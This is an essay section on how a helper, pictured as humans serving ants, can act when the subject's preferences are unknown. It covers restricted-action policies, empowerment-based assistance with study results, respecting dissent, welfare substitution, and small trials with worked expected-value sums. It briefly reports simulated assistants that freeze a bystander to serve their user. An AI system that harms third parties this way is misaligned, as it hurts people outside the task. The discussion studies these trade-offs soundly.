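If the Council gives up on finding out whether ants would want a colony on Mars, it still has to decide whether to build one. Leaving the ants on Earth is also a decision, and it may be the wrong one. Several policies let a helper choose without knowing the subject's preference, but each still assumes something about the subject.

### Limiting what the helper may do

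In the third of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they may do only familiar jobs for the ants, such as building bridges and killing predators. When a fungus strikes, they soon identify it but do nothing about it. Many colonies collapse, so the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time to study. Conitzer suggests that humans might behave this way if they had learned their duties by demonstration, or if a rule stopped them from acting on theories that ants cannot understand. The policy assumes that the list of jobs will still cover what the ants want when their circumstances change.

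In the fourth memoir, the humans may only pass on information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but some ants still die because they can't always avoid a predator they know about. The fungus kills ants here too, because nobody can explain infectious disease to them. Conitzer connects this policy with proposals for AI that only answers questions, such as "Scientist AI". The policy assumes little about what the subject wants, because the subject makes the decisions, but a lot about what the subject can understand and do. Unlike a farmer who learns that a fungus is killing her crops, an ant can't buy a fungicide, so the policy does least for the subjects that most need help.

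The humans in the fifth memoir are allowed to act on their own theories, provided that the ants can recognise the action itself. They steer infected ants away from the colony and keep the other ants away from them. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse again. Recognising an action does not mean understanding its purpose. An infected ant notices at most that something keeps turning it away from home. It does not know that humans have decided the colony's survival matters more than its return. Conitzer adds that the rule may not prevent abuses like the anteater farms, because the humans could steer ants towards anteaters for the satisfaction of rescuing them at the last minute.

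All three policies fail against the fungus, yet the ants would almost certainly want help with it, since an antifungal would mean fewer dead nestmates. So many ants die under the restrictions because they cover every action the ants can't understand, including those with results the ants clearly want. Fewer would die if the restrictions applied only where the value of an option depends on an unknown preference. But someone would have to judge which options those are, and the restrictions were meant to avoid relying on the humans' judgement.

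In the sixth memoir, the humans must leave the anthill and the rest of the ants' surroundings as they are, but may do anything else to protect them. They have filled Mars with laboratories and use many other planets to defend the ants, who don't know what a planet is. They plan to expand through the galaxy and beyond. They also watch for new diseases, are starting to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and hope one day to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes.

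This policy would presumably have stopped the fungus, and Conitzer allows that some people might accept it. He also thinks it reasonable to worry about using a whole universe to serve one species on one planet. The ants can never live anywhere else, even if they would have liked to, because moving them or altering an anthill would violate the protected core. The policy also assumes the helper can identify what the subject cares about most and separate it from everything else. Conitzer is not sure anyone can do this neatly. If the core includes nestmates, for example, the humans still have to decide whether scent or descent makes an ant a nestmate.

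### Keeping the subject's options open

A carer who doesn't know whether a patient wants the radio or a book can put both within his reach. Researchers have formalised this kind of help with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a situation as

max [H(S) − H(S | A)],

where A is a sequence of the agent's actions, S is the state of the world some fixed number of steps later, and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different futures could happen. The second is large when the agent's actions do little to settle which of them does. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

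In one example, a robot controls four doors around a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal guesses wrongly and opens only B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens B and C. It leaves the other two shut because door A is too small for her and door D leads to the same place as C. Counting where she already is, she can now reach three places, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

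Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated human, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the human wanted to go. These are the results when the human started in the centre with a block on each side:

| What the assistant did | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
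| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal, treating every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised the human's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

An assistant that inferred the human's goal was faster when its list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The human then waited beside the block. The assistant learned nothing more about the goal from this, so neither made progress. An assistant that maximised empowerment took longer but never got stuck this way.

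They then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot, and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for keeping the craft controllable. True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied after random moves. The rewarded copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft, although nobody had programmed it to.

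When Du and colleagues gave controllability too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Hovering kept every landing site available, but the players wanted to land. Both copilots also received a reward for successful landings, so the researchers had already supplied the most important fact about what the players wanted. With an ant or a silent patient, nobody may know what outcome the subject wants, or how much weight to give to keeping its options open.

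*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the method to larger problems. It uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much the human's actual behaviour influences the future, instead of how much the best possible behaviour could. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human as the cook. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

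| Assistant's method | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring the human's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random actions | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that inferred the human's reward did much worse than one that acted at random, so acting on a poor guess about what someone wants can be worse than not guessing at all.

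The same researchers prove that, over a long enough future, greater effective empowerment guarantees the human a higher minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that the human follows the Boltzmann formula and that the rewards she might have are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. Real subjects have narrower preferences. An animal that cares about food, warmth and company may gain little from being able to reach thousands of states that differ in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

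Empowerment is an even worse guide when the subject can't understand what its actions do. Suppose somebody lays 1,024 tiles outside a nest, and the first tile an ant steps on determines which of 1,024 stars a spaceship visits. The ant has up to 10 bits of influence over the future, although it doesn't know that the tiles do anything. A helper could avoid this problem by counting only outcomes that the subject can tell apart and bring about on purpose. The helper would then have a reason to offer the ants more food sources and nest sites, but no reason to send them to Mars or keep them at home.

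Giving one party more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander to simulated grids like those above, in 400 generated layouts. In 27 to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49 to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander and did so when it moved near the user. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

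Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both parties' empowerment. This increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less reward. A helper that serves ants faces the same trade-off whenever a new food source for one colony lies in another colony's territory.

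### Stopping when the subject resists

A dog that struggles, hides or refuses to move is showing that it objects to something, even if its owner can't tell what. In *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey argue that people must sometimes respect such dissent. They think animals can't consent, because consenting means deliberately waiving a right, and a dog doesn't know it has any. But a dog can assent by willingly going along with something, and dissent by resisting it.

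On their account, an animal has the right to decide a matter if it has a strong enough interest in deciding and is competent to do so, which requires understanding the relevant facts. A dog understands enough to choose between a walk and the sofa. When an animal has this right, others may not override its decision for the sake of its well-being, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even for the patient's own good. So if the dog refuses the walk, its owner shouldn't drag it out because exercise is healthy.

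A dog that refuses a walk doesn't know that exercise is healthy. It is competent to choose between a walk and the sofa, but not between a strong heart and a weak one, and its refusal decides both. The owner has to decide whether to treat the refusal as a choice about the walk or about the dog's health before she knows whether she has to respect it.

This problem is more acute with visits to the vet. In a reply to reviewers of *What Would Miffy Do?*, an article about people consenting on animals' behalf, the author remarks that an animal's instinct would probably be to run away from the vet. But Johnson, in *Dissenting Animals*, describes her terrier Oscar, who loves going and seems to know the vet is there to help. A dog that does run away is objecting to the needle or the strange room, and has no view about vaccination.

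A lack of resistance is also weak evidence of agreement. Pepper and Healey say that more important matters require clearer signs of assent. Passive indifference may be enough for stroking an animal, but not for riding it. They acknowledge that a vulnerable subject may be too frightened to resist. Yet they say a dog assents if it reluctantly accepts a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen. Since the stronger party usually sets the alternatives, it could get assent to almost anything by making the other option bad enough.

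Respecting dissent therefore works best as a limit on other policies. It can stop a helper from doing something the subject notices and hates, if the subject can show it. A patient who can't move has no way to object, and an ant that sits quietly in a spaceship hasn't agreed to the trip, because it doesn't know it is on one.

### Serving welfare instead

The helper can also stop looking for the preference and do what it thinks is best for the subject. New York's highest court did roughly this when it treated John Storar as an infant instead of asking what he would have wanted. This would not count as success under Conitzer's ground rules, but a helper that has used all the evidence about preferences may have no better basis for acting.

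Welfare is often easier to observe than an unknown preference. A vet can find an infection or a broken leg without knowing how the animal ranks its options. But she still needs a view about what makes the animal's life go well. A helper that thinks only pleasure and pain matter would have no welfare reason to save ants from a fungus if ants turned out to feel nothing, even though their behaviour suggests that they would want to be saved.

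A helper that substitutes welfare for preference should say so. If the Council says it thinks a steady climate is good for ants, critics can point to ants that get sick in one. That evidence is harder to use against a claim about what the ants would want if they understood, because the claim is about hypothetical ants. Being open about the substitution also makes it easier to limit it to cases where the preference is unknown. For example, the Council can decide whether to return a crumb without a theory of ant welfare, because it already knows what the ants prefer.

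A helper can serve the subject's welfare without making every decision for it. Pepper and Healey argue that animals are often better placed than people to know what they enjoy, and that having some control over their lives can itself be good for them. A helper that agrees will leave many everyday choices to the subject, even if it makes the medical ones.

### Trying something small first

Suppose humans have built a new kind of nest with a constant temperature, and think there is a 70% chance that an ant colony would prefer it to its old one. They could move the colony and demolish the old nest, join the two nests with a tunnel for a month, or do nothing. The table gives each outcome a value to the ants.

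| Option | Value if the ants prefer the new nest (70%) | Value if they don't (30%) | Expected value | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the colony for good | 10 | −20 | 1 | 20 |
| Join the nests for a month | 2 | −1 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Moving the colony has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the trial has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If the ants prefer the new nest, moving them is best, the trial is 8 worse, and doing nothing is 10 worse. If they don't, doing nothing is best, the trial is 1 worse, and moving them is 20 worse. The trial therefore has both the highest expected value and the smallest worst-case regret.

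Its lead in expected value is tiny, and moving the colony would have the higher expected value if the probability rose above about 70.4%. But the table leaves out what the humans could learn from the trial. If the trial showed for certain which nest the ants prefer, the humans could move the colony only if it preferred the new nest. That would add 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 8.1.

A less reliable trial is still useful. Suppose a colony that prefers the new nest has an 80% chance of settling there during the month, and one that doesn't has a 30% chance. If the ants settle, the probability that they prefer the new nest rises from 70% to 86%, and moving them for good is worth about 5.8. If they don't settle, the probability falls to 40%, and the humans should leave them where they are. The ants settle 65% of the time, so the trial adds about 3.8, for a total of 4.9. Carrying their young back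 through the tunnel would also be a form of dissent, and a reason to end the trial early.

Such a trial may not be possible for a colony on Mars. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, founding the colony has a higher expected value than doing nothing (1 against 0) but also a larger worst-case regret (20 against 10). The expected value is positive only if the probability is above two thirds. A Council member who puts it at 70% should therefore vote for the colony, and one who puts it at 65%, which gives an expected value of −0.5, should vote against. More evidence may never bring these two members to agree, so it would be rash to let such a small difference decide the vote. Waiting seems better if the humans could still go later, but inaction can also be irreversible, as it was for the colonies that died of the fungus.

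A small trial isn't necessarily reversible. An ant that travels for a month at close to the speed of light misses far more than a month with its colony, and nobody can give that time back. If a short trip benefits the ant by at most 2 but a mistake harms it by the full 20, the expected value is at most 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.6, which is worse than staying at home.

Even a reversible trial teaches the humans nothing if the subject can't register the result. Ants can feel the temperature of a nest, but an ant on the spaceship will behave the same way whether or not it would value what the trip is for, so the 70% stays at 70%. The humans also wouldn't know when to stop. If they took the ant's calm as approval and kept extending the trip, they could cause the loss they had hoped to avoid by starting small.
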